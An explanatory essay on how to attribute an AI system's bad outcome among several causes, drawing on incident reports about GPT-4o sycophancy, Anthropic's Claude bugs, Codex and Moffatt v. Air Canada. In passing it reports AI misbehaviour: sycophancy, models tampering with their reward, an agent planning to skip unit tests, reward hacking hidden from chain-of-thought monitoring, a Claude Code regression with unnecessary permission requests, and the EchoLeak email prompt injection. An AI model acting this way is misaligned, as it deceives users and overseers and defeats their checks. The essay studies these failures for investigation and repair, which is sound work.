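# When an AI system fails in several ways at once: how to attribute one bad outcome

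## Failure modes, causes and what an attribution is for

Failure attribution means establishing why an AI system produced a particular bad result. In a hypothetical case, a shop's customer-service assistant, built on a language model, promises a customer a refund that the company does not owe. Its developers had trained it on customers' thumbs-up ratings, which made it more likely to give replies that customers liked. It was also reading an out-of-date copy of the refund policy, and someone had switched off the review step that should check such promises before they reach a customer. The difficulty is determining which of these caused the promise.

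When several failures precede a bad outcome and someone asks which one caused it, "all of them" is a fair first answer and may well be true. But people who ask usually want a shorter list, and many of their tools are designed to produce one. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) reproduces the instructions for a language model that grades the work of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps with software tools. The instructions allow for several distinct failures in one session but require the grader to report exactly one "primary failure mode".

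### The basic terms

A failure mode is a distinct way a system can go wrong, described apart from any one incident. Engineers used the term long before anyone applied it to AI. An electrical relay has only a few failure modes (its contacts fail to open, or fail to close), but corrosion, a weak spring or an abnormal current can cause either one. So naming the failure mode does not explain why it happened. "The assistant promises money the company does not owe" is a failure mode, and the ratings, the old policy and the missing review are possible causes.

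The outcome is the event to be explained, here the promise. The harm is any injury or loss that follows from it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adopts the OECD's definitions, in which an AI incident is an event that leads directly or indirectly to harms such as injury, property damage or a violation of rights, and a hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. If the customer never claims the refund, the outcome has occurred without any harm. The outcome and the harm can also have different causes. A customer who spends the money in advance helps to cause the loss but did nothing to cause the promise.

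A contributing cause is a condition that helped produce the outcome, whether or not it would have been enough alone. A root cause is a contributing cause far enough back in the chain that removing it would stop the failure from recurring by the same route. How far back is far enough depends partly on how long investigators keep looking, so the "root cause" in an incident report partly reflects where they stopped. For example, they might find that a policy was out of date because nobody had the job of updating it, and that nobody had the job because of a reorganisation. They could keep tracing the causes back, usually to some human decision.

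A primary cause is the contributing cause that someone singles out for a stated purpose, such as repair or liability. The purpose is part of the definition, and leaving it unstated causes confusion because the primary cause can differ from one purpose to another. Under the grading instructions in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, a missing permission does not count as an agent failure if the agent runs into it and reports it honestly. That rule is sensible for grading agents, but an engineer who has to get the whole system working again might call the missing permission the primary cause.

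### One event and a rate of events

"What caused this promise?" and "What causes promises like this?" are different questions. Suppose someone loads a die so that it lands on six one time in three instead of one time in six. Over 600 throws, it will show about 200 sixes, where a fair die would show about 100. The loading explains the extra hundred, but the counts can't show whether the loading caused any particular six, because a fair die throws sixes too.

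Training on ratings may make generous promises more common across all conversations, but this customer might have got the same promise from an assistant trained in some other way, given the old policy. Conversely, if an employee uploads the wrong policy for one afternoon, that mistake explains the afternoon's promises but barely changes the yearly rate.

Ezell and colleagues make a similar distinction in their framework. System factors are features of training and design that stay the same across uses, and they can cause entire classes of incidents. Contextual factors belong to a particular deployment and trigger a failure there. In one of their examples, a support agent looks up customers' order histories, but a limit on the number of lookups occasionally blocks it, and the customer gets generic advice. The limit explains that customer's poor answer. Explaining why such answers recur also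 requires knowing how often traffic reaches the limit and why the agent was built to give advice instead of reporting the blocked lookup.

The two questions also need different evidence. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes causal analysis of a single incident, which reconstructs what happened and why, from aggregate analysis, which looks for patterns across many. Aggregate analysis depends on counting incidents, but nobody has settled whether a failure that recurs is one incident or many. The paper also cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents, so a rate estimated from the monitors' alerts alone would have missed more than a third of them.

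### Where an AI system can fail

Causes can lie in different parts of a system and its surroundings. Researchers classify these locations in various ways, but seven cover most causes.

1. The training objective. Developers cannot score "serve the customer properly" directly, so they optimise something they can measure. That measurable stand-in is a proxy. Proxy failure is a loss on the real goal that comes from optimising or selecting on the proxy; another name for it is Goodhart failure, after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, describe an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, but no better at being right.

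2. The learned goal. A system can draw the wrong goal even from a sound objective. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system learns a goal that fits its training but is wrong in new situations. In the standard example, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recounts, a game-playing agent received a reward if and only if it collected a coin. During training, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level went together, and the agent learned to go to the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent went past it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, stress that such a system pursues its undesired goal competently.

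3. Capability. In a capability failure the system was directed at the right goal but could not achieve it. An assistant that applies the correct refund period and then miscounts the days since the purchase has failed in this way. Bengio and colleagues include failed calculations in their table of documented reliability problems.

4. Data and infrastructure. The model may do its part properly with bad material, or the software around it may break. The out-of-date policy belongs here. So does a case from Ezell and colleagues, in which a coding agent leaves a bug in place because the surrounding software does not pass on all the error messages.

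5. The task or environment. A request may be ambiguous, or the situation may contain something nobody told the system. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, imagine an assistant that makes a joke about death to a user who, unknown to the assistant, is at a funeral.

6. Oversight. Tests, filters and human reviewers can let a bad output through, or can be absent, as in the refund case. A security scanner that checks an agent's tools for hidden malicious instructions may miss some of them.

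7. Use. People can direct a system towards harm, as when a hacker gets its help in attacking critical infrastructure, or they can rely on its answers where they should have checked.

Problems with the training objective, the learned goal and capability are easy to confuse from outside, since each appears as a model doing the wrong thing. *AgentRx* (2026), which presents a method for diagnosing failed agent runs, includes a checklist for the person or program reading the log. The reader checks whether the agent's goal matches the user's, whether the agent had all the information required at that step, whether its claim is absent from everything available to it up to then, and whether the request requires a tool or ability it lacks. The check on the claim helps classify the refund promise. If the old policy really did grant the refund, the promise had a basis in the evidence, and "invention"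 is the wrong label for it even though the promise was false.

The training objective also sometimes gets more blame than it deserves, because every proxy is imperfect and an investigator can find a gap in any of them after a failure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a failure-mode analysis of catastrophic risk, argues that a mismatch between the specified goal and the human one does not by itself establish a consequential defect. Whether an omission is dangerous depends on the task, the environment and the actions available to the system. Investigators have to trace an observed failure to specification, learning, execution or some interaction of these, rather than assume that the objective caused it. The refund assistant's training on ratings is a reason to examine the ratings, but it does not establish that they caused the failure.

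### Why two labels can be true of the same event

More than one of the seven places can help explain the same failure, because some describe what the developers put in, others what the trained model does, and others the circumstances in which it failed. Shah and colleagues, in their 2025 paper, use the example of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. In the research they draw on, a model's evaluation of an argument agreed with the user's stated view of it 80% of the time. They list two possible reasons. Human raters may have given better feedback to responses that matched their own views, which is a fault in the training inputs. Some part of the trained model may also infer the user's sentiment and let it influence the evaluation, which is a fault in the model's workings. If both are right, the faulty inputs produced the faulty workings, and both are real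 causes of the sycophancy.

In other cases, two labels describe two separate defects. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that developers can specify a goal imperfectly and that the system can then also generalise badly from it. Shah and colleagues cite an experiment of this sort, in which models trained where they could exploit small flaws in the specification, for instance by flattering users, occasionally went on to tamper with their own code and change their reward. Repairing one of two separate defects may leave the other in place. If the labels instead describe one mechanism at two levels, listing them as separate causes counts it twice.

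In a real case similar to the refund assistant's training, labels from different places applied at once. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it excessively flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* reports that the update added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside other changes. The company's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have tipped the model towards sycophancy. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's further explanation, which describes a failure of the training objective: the changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

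It was also a failure of oversight. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, offline evaluations missed the problem, and OpenAI had told testers to focus on tone and style without asking them explicitly about sycophancy. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because of positive results from trials with users. OpenAI says such trials usually look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, among other measures. The kind of rating that may have made the model sycophantic therefore probably also helped get it approved, which a strict division between "bad objective" and "bad oversight" would hide.

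### What an attribution is for

If several descriptions are true, the choice among them depends mostly on what the attribution is for. Existing reporting schemes have not agreed on that purpose. Sidhu and colleagues observe that an incident report can provide enough information for a causal analysis, merely flag an event that deserves investigation, or help identify patterns across many events, and that each aim calls for different information. Under the European Commission's draft template, the initial report needs to give only the likely cause, and the definitive root cause is left to a final report. The OECD's framework covers whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor.

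One purpose of attribution is repair, which requires identifying something that the person asking can change. Ezell and colleagues note that a faulty reward function could count as a system factor, because it is part of the system, or as a contextual factor, because it encodes the task. They advise analysts to choose whichever category best helps to identify a remedy. Different people can apply different remedies. When a web page with hidden instructions hijacks an agent, the developer can improve the filtering of inputs, and the business that runs the agent can block the site. In the refund case, restoring the review step and replacing the policy are far quicker than retraining the model, so an engineer may reasonably put them first without believing that the ratings mattered less.

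Someone who wants to predict whether a failure will recur needs to know which cause will persist. Once the company replaces the old policy, the assistant may stop making this particular refund promise. But if training on ratings has made it too ready to please, it may next make a false promise about a delivery date or a warranty, which the new refund policy won't prevent. Broad categories can hide the differences that matter for prediction. Ezell and colleagues relay an example of two accidents with the same autonomous vehicle and similar injuries, one involving unexpected braking and the other a misidentified stop sign. A broad scheme could classify both as collisions caused by a shift away from the training conditions. A forecaster needs to distinguish them because the two failures would tend to recur on different roads.

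The third purpose is to assign blame or compensation, which can be done with little knowledge of the mechanism. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia, is close to the refund case. Jake Moffatt booked a flight after his grandmother's death, and the chatbot on the airline's website suggested that he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards, which the airline did not permit. The law firm Lerners notes that the chatbot's reply linked to a page stating the correct policy, which Moffatt did not read. Mondaq's *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man* reports that the tribunal found the airline owed users of the chatbot a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to ensure that the chatbot was accurate. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages, essentially the difference between the two fares.

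That test concerns the airline's conduct. The passenger did not have to show whether the false statement came from training, a stale document or invention, which an outsider could rarely do. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, assume that outsiders seldom know the exact causes of AI incidents and must infer likely ones from public information. Bengio and colleagues list what appears to be the same episode under "hallucination", the usual word for false or fabricated output. An engineer who accepted both that label and the tribunal's finding of negligence would still not know what to repair.

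The mechanism can matter later in a dispute over money. Suppose the shop pays the customer and then tries to recover the sum from the firm that trained its assistant. The shop was responsible for the old policy and the disabled review, but the firm may have been responsible for the ratings, so the technical question that did not matter to the customer now decides who pays. Bengio and colleagues expect this kind of liability to be hardest to attribute when several agents act together and it is hard to tell when or how the failure occurred.

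## How several failure modes combine in one outcome

The refund promise has three candidate causes: the training on ratings, the old policy and the missing review. What would have prevented the promise depends on how these causes combined. Two faults may produce a bad outcome only when both are present. One may enlarge, trigger or hide another, or they may just have occurred in the same month. These patterns leave different evidence, and an investigator who assumes the wrong one will misinterpret what happens after a repair.

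### Joint causes

Joint causes are conditions that are each necessary for an outcome and only together sufficient for it. Suppose the assistant took its promise from the old policy, and the missing review would have stopped it. Either correcting the policy or restoring the review would then have prevented the promise. The but-for test checks whether the outcome would still have happened without a given condition. Here the result is the same for both conditions, which confirms that both contributed but gives no reason to rank one above the other.

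Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, edits a file by submitting a patch, which is a list of the lines to change. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), written on behalf of the team that builds Codex, reports that when a patch failed, the model sometimes deleted the whole file to rewrite it. This works if the agent finishes, and interrupting an agent is normally harmless, but an interruption just after the deletion can leave the user without the file.

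When a failure requires several conditions at once, some of them can be present for months without causing any damage. The failure starts only when the last condition appears, so people tend to blame the most recent change. Removing any one of the conditions stops the failure, so a successful repair doesn't show that the repaired part was more at fault than the others.

Richard Cook (1998), in *How Complex Systems Fail*, treats joint causes as the normal case. Cook was a physician, and his note on patient safety, which never appeared in a journal, has become a standard reference for people who investigate software outages. His argument starts from defences. People who run hazardous systems such as hospitals and power stations add backups, training and procedures over the years, and these stop most faults before they do damage. An accident therefore needs several small faults to join up. Cook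 adds that such systems always contain a changing mixture of faults, which their operators regard as minor because none of them is enough to cause an accident alone. (He also rejects the whole idea of a root cause, which is a further step and a disputed one.)

John Allspaw applies this to web services in the Kitchen Soap post *Each necessary, but only jointly sufficient*. He criticises the "Five Whys", a method in which investigators start from the outcome and keep asking why, because it leads them to follow a single line of events and miss the surrounding conditions. A reader commented that people often identify a root cause by naming one thing the team could have done to prevent the outage. The reader objected that a disaster can have more than one cause even if a single action would have prevented it.

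Cook's claim is most convincing for systems that have many defences. He supports it with general observation rather than counts of accidents, and it can come close to being true by definition. If a missing safeguard counts as a contributor, then any single fault that reaches users has at least two causes, the fault itself and the lack of anything to stop it. The claim also cannot hold for every accident, because when either of two causes would have been enough alone, neither was necessary. The claim is still a good reason to keep looking after finding the first fault.

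OpenAI says it tests many small adjustments to a model's training independently and then combines them into one update. Two changes that do harm only together will both pass the separate tests, so the evaluation of the combined model has to catch them. That evaluation missed the flattery in the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

### Amplification and chains

In amplification, one cause produces the failure and another makes it worse or more frequent. This may have happened in the GPT-4o episode. OpenAI saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations worsened the effects of the model's flattery, though it had no evidence that memory increased flattery broadly. An amplifier usually produces more of a symptom that people had already seen, so its introduction coincides with the rise in complaints rather than with the first complaint. Removing it returns the failure to its earlier level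 but leaves the original fault in place.

A chain is a sequence in which one failure triggers the next. For example, a travel agent built on a language model misreads a date, which leads it to book the wrong flight and then a hotel for the wrong night. The symptoms differ, but they appear in a fixed order. Correcting the date would prevent all of them, while a check on hotel bookings would prevent only the last. Most chains also depend on joint causes at each link. Here, the wrong flight leads to the wrong hotel only because nothing compares the bookings with the customer's request.

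### Three bugs at Anthropic in 2025

Users of Claude, Anthropic's language model, began to complain in early August 2025 that its answers had got worse. Anthropic at first found these complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, but they continued, and by late August the company had opened an investigation. Its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three separate bugs in the infrastructure that runs the model.

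| Bug | Introduced | Effect | Models | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | August 5 | Some short requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | Sonnet 4 | Fix deployed September 4, on all platforms by September 18 |
| Output corruption | August 25 | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious syntax errors in code | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28, Sonnet 4 until September 2 | Rolled back September 2 |
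| Token-selection bug | August 25 or 26 (the post gives both) | The most probable next word sometimes dropped out | Haiku 3.5 confirmed, Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 possible | Rolled back September 4 for Haiku 3.5, September 12 for Opus 3, later for Sonnet 4 as a precaution |

The routing error is a clear case of amplification. At first it affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On August 29 engineers made a routine change to load balancing, the distribution of requests among servers, that unintentionally sent more short requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, twenty times the original share. Complaints spiked on August 29, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with such an ordinary-looking change. Reversing the change would presumably have brought the share back towards 0.8% but left the routing error in place.

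Routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's follow-up requests were likely to go there too. Suppose 1,000 people send ten requests each, and 80 of the 10,000 requests are misrouted. If each error were independent, nearly 80 people would get a bad answer, usually just one, and most would think little of it. If routing were completely sticky, eight people would get ten bad answers each and the other 992 would notice nothing, so the two groups would give accurate but contradictory accounts of the service. In the actual incident, about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during the period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The misrouted share of requests never rose above 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, so customers there had little reason to believe the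 complaints.

The token-selection bug is a case of masking, in which one defect or workaround hides the effect of another. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software then picks from the likely ones. In December 2024 Anthropic discovered that its software for TPUs, Google's AI chips, occasionally dropped the most probable token when the randomness setting was zero, and engineers added a workaround.

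In August 2025 the engineers traced the problem to numerical precision. Some operations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could identify different tokens as the most probable. The engineers rewrote the code to fix this mismatch and removed the workaround, believing they had solved the underlying problem. But the workaround had also been masking a different bug, in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. That method sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests that a chip processes together).

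Masking makes the timing of a failure misleading. The bad answers started with the August rewrite and would have stopped if it had been undone, so a simple before-and-after comparison points to the rewrite, even though it was a correct repair and the defective method was older. Surfing Complexity's *Not causal chains, but interactions and adaptations* makes the general point that changing a component to prevent one bad interaction can allow others. When a failure appears just after someone fixes or removes something, it is worth asking what the old arrangement had been preventing.

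The three bugs are an example of overlap, in which unrelated faults produce similar symptoms at the same time. Users experienced all of them as "Claude has got worse", but each bug had its own symptoms, platforms and rates. Someone using Opus 4.1 in late August could get stray Thai characters but was not exposed to the routing error, while someone using Sonnet 4 a few days later may have been exposed to all three bugs. The token-selection bug was erratic even by itself, because its behaviour depended on which operations ran before or after it and on whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

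Such complaints look like random noise when pooled. Anthropic's regular evaluations also missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and the company's privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Sorting the complaints by model, platform and date reveals the overlap, because each fault then has its own start and end. Another sign of overlap is that repairs reduce the complaints without ending them. The September 2 rollback dealt with the stray characters, but the fix for the routing error came two days later and took another two weeks to reach every platform.

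### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

The following spring, Claude Code users complained for weeks that the tool had become slower and less intelligent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, again traces the complaints to three separate changes. This time the changes were in the product built around the model. The API, which developers use to send requests directly to the model, was unaffected.

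On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default "reasoning effort" from high to medium. This setting controls how long the model thinks before it acts. Long thinking had sometimes made the program appear frozen, and internal tests suggested that medium effort was much faster and only slightly less intelligent on most tasks. Users disagreed, and the company reversed the change on April 7.

On March 26, Anthropic shipped a change meant to save money and time when someone resumed a session after more than an hour. The software was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, but a bug made it do so at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude therefore kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions. People saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

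On April 16 Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt, the standing text the model receives before a user's request. The instruction limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20. It says the instruction hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes, which suggests that this failure also had joint causes.

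The company gives a number for only one effect on quality, a 3% drop on one evaluation, so outsiders cannot work out how much of the decline came from each change. Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?* and The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* both refer to three bugs, but only the March 26 change contained code that did not work as intended. The lower effort setting and the word limits worked as designed but were poor decisions. Better code review might have caught the bug, but it would not have caught the other two problems.

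Claude Code stores a copy of the conversation it has already processed, which makes the next request cheaper. The bug kept removing reasoning from the conversation, so requests could no longer use the stored copy. Anthropic believes this is why some people reported reaching their usage limits faster than expected. Complaints about forgetfulness and usage limits therefore probably had the same cause, whereas the general complaint that Claude Code had become less intelligent had several.

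Masking occurred here too, but it hid the bug mainly from the engineers. Anthropic was running an internal experiment on message queuing that made the bug harder to reproduce. A separate change to how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the versions that customers used. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

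The dates help explain why the episode looked like vague, inconsistent decline. From March 4 to March 26, only the lower effort setting was active. It then overlapped with the caching bug until April 7, and the bug continued alone until April 10. Users who had installed the fix then had about six days with none of the three problems before the word limits arrived. Anyone who had manually kept the effort setting on high would have avoided the first problem, and anyone who never left a session idle for an hour would have avoided the second. A user who saw the effort setting return to high on April 7 and still had a forgetful assistant on April 8 might reasonably have decided that effort had nothing to do with the forgetfulness.

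Many people looked for one cause anyway. Mint reports speculation that Anthropic was lowering quality to save money, and Fortune (2026) reports that some users felt "gaslit" by the company's response. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* describes an analysis of more than 6,800 coding sessions by Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip company AMD. She found that cases of Claude giving up early, avoiding responsibility or asking for unnecessary permission rose from zero in early March to around ten a day.

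Her data may also have mixed real changes with a change in what she could observe. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that an update had hidden the model's reasoning from the saved transcripts without reducing it, and that this had probably affected the analysis. He listed two real changes to explain a reported 67% fall in the depth of reasoning by late February. One was a new default, from February 9, that let the model decide how long to think. The other was the lower effort setting, which he dated to March 3. The March change came too late to explain the February fall, so the remaining explanations are the February 9 default, the hidden reasoning or something nobody had identified. The February 9 change is not among the three in Anthropic's postmortem.

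### When there is no large cause to find

The overlapping problems can also all be small. OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex in October 2025, and Tibo reports that the team found no single large problem that explained them. Some older hardware performed slightly worse. A bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

A change in how people used Codex also contributed. When a conversation nearly reaches the maximum length the model can read, Codex replaces it with a summary and continues from there. Tests confirmed that performance fell as the number of summaries in a session rose. A growing share of sessions used these summaries, so Codex could get worse on average without anyone introducing a new fault. The team ruled out some other suspected causes, including the web search feature, two months of prompt changes and a pair of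 stray line breaks in the requests.

Even a careful list of small causes can be incomplete. The developer John Zachary Fitch reports that a Codex release of October 1, 2025 changed the environment variables of the programs that Codex launched on a user's computer. By his account, the problem produced no obvious error message, appeared only in certain set-ups, and remained after OpenAI published its findings. He reported it in January 2026. This is one developer's account of his own discovery, but it fits the pattern, since a fault that affects few people barely changes an average.

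### Overdetermination and pre-emption

An outcome is overdetermined when two or more causes were present and each was enough to produce it alone. For example, the refund assistant might read both the policy document and the shop's help page when both are out of date and either would have led it to make the promise. Correcting only one of them would not prevent the promise, because the other would still be wrong. Under the but-for test, neither source counts as a cause, even though together they produced the promise.

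The sign of overdetermination is that the bad outcome persists when either fault is fixed alone but disappears when both are fixed. A team that fixes one suspected fault at a time, and restores it before fixing the next, can wrongly rule out both. Formal tests deal with this by changing several conditions together. Some of the bad Sonnet 4 answers at the end of August 2025 could have been overdetermined, since more than one of Anthropic's bugs may have affected the same request, but no one could tell from the answers alone.

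In pre-emption, one cause produces an outcome before a second cause can, though the second would have been enough on its own. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes a customer database at two o'clock, and a faulty clean-up script was due to delete it at three. The agent caused the loss, even though the script would have deleted the data an hour later. A but-for test wrongly rules out the agent's mistake as a cause unless the investigator describes the outcome narrowly, as the loss of the data at two o'clock.

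An investigator can distinguish this from overdetermination with a detailed log, which will show one complete path from cause to outcome and another that stops short. Here, the second path is the script that ran at three o'clock and found nothing to delete. Someone assigning blame will care about the completed path, but an engineer has to repair both, because if only the agent were fixed, the script would cause the next loss at three instead of two.

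### Safeguards that fail together

When a bad output gets past several safeguards, a single condition may have disabled them all, even if it looks as if several things went wrong separately. If the shop's reviewer would have checked promises against the same out-of-date policy, restoring the review step would have added no protection.

Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much the risk of harm depends on whether failures are correlated. They consider ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1, where harm occurs only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, the probability of harm is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, so that all ten techniques fail on the same occasions, the probability is 0.1. That is ten times the risk of relying on one technique that fails with probability 0.01.

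Real safeguards probably fall between these extremes, but even a modest shared weakness removes most of the benefit. Take two safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, and suppose that half of those failures come from a shared condition, present 5% of the time, which disables both. On the remaining 95% of occasions they fail independently, each with probability 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. The probability that both fail is then

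0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053.

Multiplying 0.1 by 0.1 would have given 0.01, about five times too low. Adding eight more safeguards with the same weakness lowers the correct figure only to 0.05, because they all still fail under the shared condition.

Dung and Mai then compare seven AI safety techniques to see which have weaknesses in common. They check each against seven "failure modes", meaning conditions under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. Training on human feedback, training on feedback from another AI system, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model are all easy to add to current training methods, and they share almost all of these failure modes. All three could fail, for instance, if judging an answer is not much easier than producing one. They could also fail as models become more capable, though in different ways. Human raters cannot give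 accurate feedback on work far beyond their own skills, while a sudden jump in capability from one generation of models to the next could leave an AI evaluator or a weaker supervisor unable to give good feedback to the new model. Six of the seven techniques could fail if a model generalises dangerously from its safety training.

Some pairs of safety techniques share far fewer failure modes. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, and the method could fail if they collude. Representation engineering, which alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty, does not have that weakness. It could fail if a model learned early in training to pretend to be safe, but debate might expose the pretence. Dung and Mai conclude that, if the two techniques are compatible, combining them would cover almost all the conditions they consider.

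The paper presents its analysis as exploratory and theoretical, and parts of it are unsettled. Its table marks iterated amplification as free of the risks of deception and collusion, but its text says the technique may be prone to both. A shared weakness shows only that two techniques can fail together, and estimating how often they do would take data that nobody has yet. The paper does establish that anyone who multiplies failure rates together is assuming the failures are independent and needs a reason for that assumption.

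Anthropic's caching bug of March 2026 illustrates the problem in ordinary software. It got past human code review, automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and employees' own use of the product. If those six checks were independent and each missed one bug in ten, only one bug in a million would get through. But this bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which quick automated tests probably seldom reach. An unrelated display change also hid it in most command-line sessions.

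The reviewers may also have missed the bug for the same reason. It was at a point where several systems met, and when Anthropic later gave its automated reviewer the code from all the relevant repositories, Opus 4.7 found the bug, though Opus 4.6 still did not. Anthropic has since begun giving the reviewer that wider context, and it plans to have more of its staff use the exact version that customers use. Both measures address conditions that several checks shared, and adding a seventh check of the same kind would not have changed those conditions.

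## Reconstructing the event and listing the possible causes

An investigator usually starts without knowing how many faults there were or how they combined. The first stage is to say exactly what went wrong, secure the records, and list everything that could have produced the outcome, including combinations of faults.

### Stating the outcome as a contrast

"Why did the assistant promise a refund?" has several compatible answers. The question is more precise when it includes what should have happened instead. Asking why the assistant promised the refund rather than refusing it points to the old policy and the training on ratings. Asking why the promise reached the customer rather than being stopped at review points to the missing review step. If another customer made the same request on Monday and was refused, the investigator can also ask why the two were treated differently. Training alone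 can't explain that difference if the same model answered both.

*Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987), a paper on software that finds broken parts in circuits, treats a symptom as a difference between a prediction and an observation. In its example, "F is observed to be 10, not 12", F is one of the circuit's outputs and 12 is the value calculated for a working circuit. Nobody can calculate a language model's correct reply this way, so the investigator has to choose a comparison, such as the written policy, an earlier version of the assistant, or the replies other customers received.

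A vague contrast makes the rest of the work harder. The August 2025 complaint that "Claude has got worse" gave Anthropic's engineers little to search for. With "Opus 4.1 puts Thai characters into English answers, and did not do so before August 25", they would have known which model and which week to examine. The statement should also leave out any explanation. "The assistant hallucinated a refund" assumes the model was at fault, and someone who starts there may never check whether the policy document granted the refund.

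### Records and timeline

Records can disappear while people are still discussing what happened. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a usage policy violation. Some customers have agreements under which the provider stores nothing. Repairs can also destroy evidence. If the shop overwrites its old refund policy before anyone copies it, nobody can later establish what the assistant read.

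The framework that Ezell and colleagues propose calls for activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. Applied to the refund case, it gives roughly this list:

| Record | What to keep | Question for the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Model inputs | System prompt, customer's messages, full text of retrieved documents | Did the model receive the old policy? |
| Model outputs | Replies, planned actions, recorded reasoning | Where did the promise first appear? |
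| Logs of the surrounding software | Filters, classifiers and review queue, with timestamps | Did any check run? |
| Versions and settings | Exact model and system version, randomness setting, random seeds | Can someone run the conversation again under the same conditions? |
| Change logs | Changes to training data, feedback, learning methods and software | When did customers' ratings enter the training? |
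| Tool state | Contents before, during and after use, plus any errors | Did the order lookup return the right purchase date? |

A conversation log can leave out the cause. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to bring up alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The users' questions did not explain why, and confirming the cause required the system prompt or a record of changes to it. Ezell and colleagues point out that an agent's log of browser snapshots may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

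The investigator needs two timelines. One follows the conversation from the customer's question to the promise, and it should include steps that should have happened but didn't, since a review that never ran may leave no entry in the log. The other covers changes to the system over the preceding months, because a defect may be much older than the failure, and the latest change may only have removed a workaround that hid it. Noting the source of each date helps. Boris Cherny dated the lowering of Claude Code's effort setting to March 3, while Anthropic's postmortem gives March 4, and that difference would matter if complaints had begun on March 3.

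Without these records, an inquiry may be able to describe what happened but not explain it. EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An email containing hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could infer from public information that the surrounding software had not filtered out the malicious email, but they could not tell whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. A repair for one of these faults might not fix the other.

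### What a model's stated reasoning can show

Many models write out a chain of thought, which is reasoning that comes before the answer or action. Sometimes this reasoning comes close to a confession. During an evaluation of one of OpenAI's agents, for example, the chain of thought contained a plan to cheat by skipping unit tests, the small automatic checks on whether code works.

But Ezell and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, does not always match the reasoning that produces its output. Training can also make the chain of thought less informative. They cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) on reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Strong training pressure on the chain of thought, such as penalties for reasoning about reward hacking, could lead models to hide the bad behaviour. An investigator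 therefore needs to know how the developers trained the model before deciding how far to trust a chain of thought that shows no bad behaviour.

This makes the evidence lopsided. If the refund assistant's reasoning included "the customer will rate this badly if I refuse", that would be a good reason to investigate the ratings, but the absence of such a sentence would be only weak evidence that the ratings played no part.

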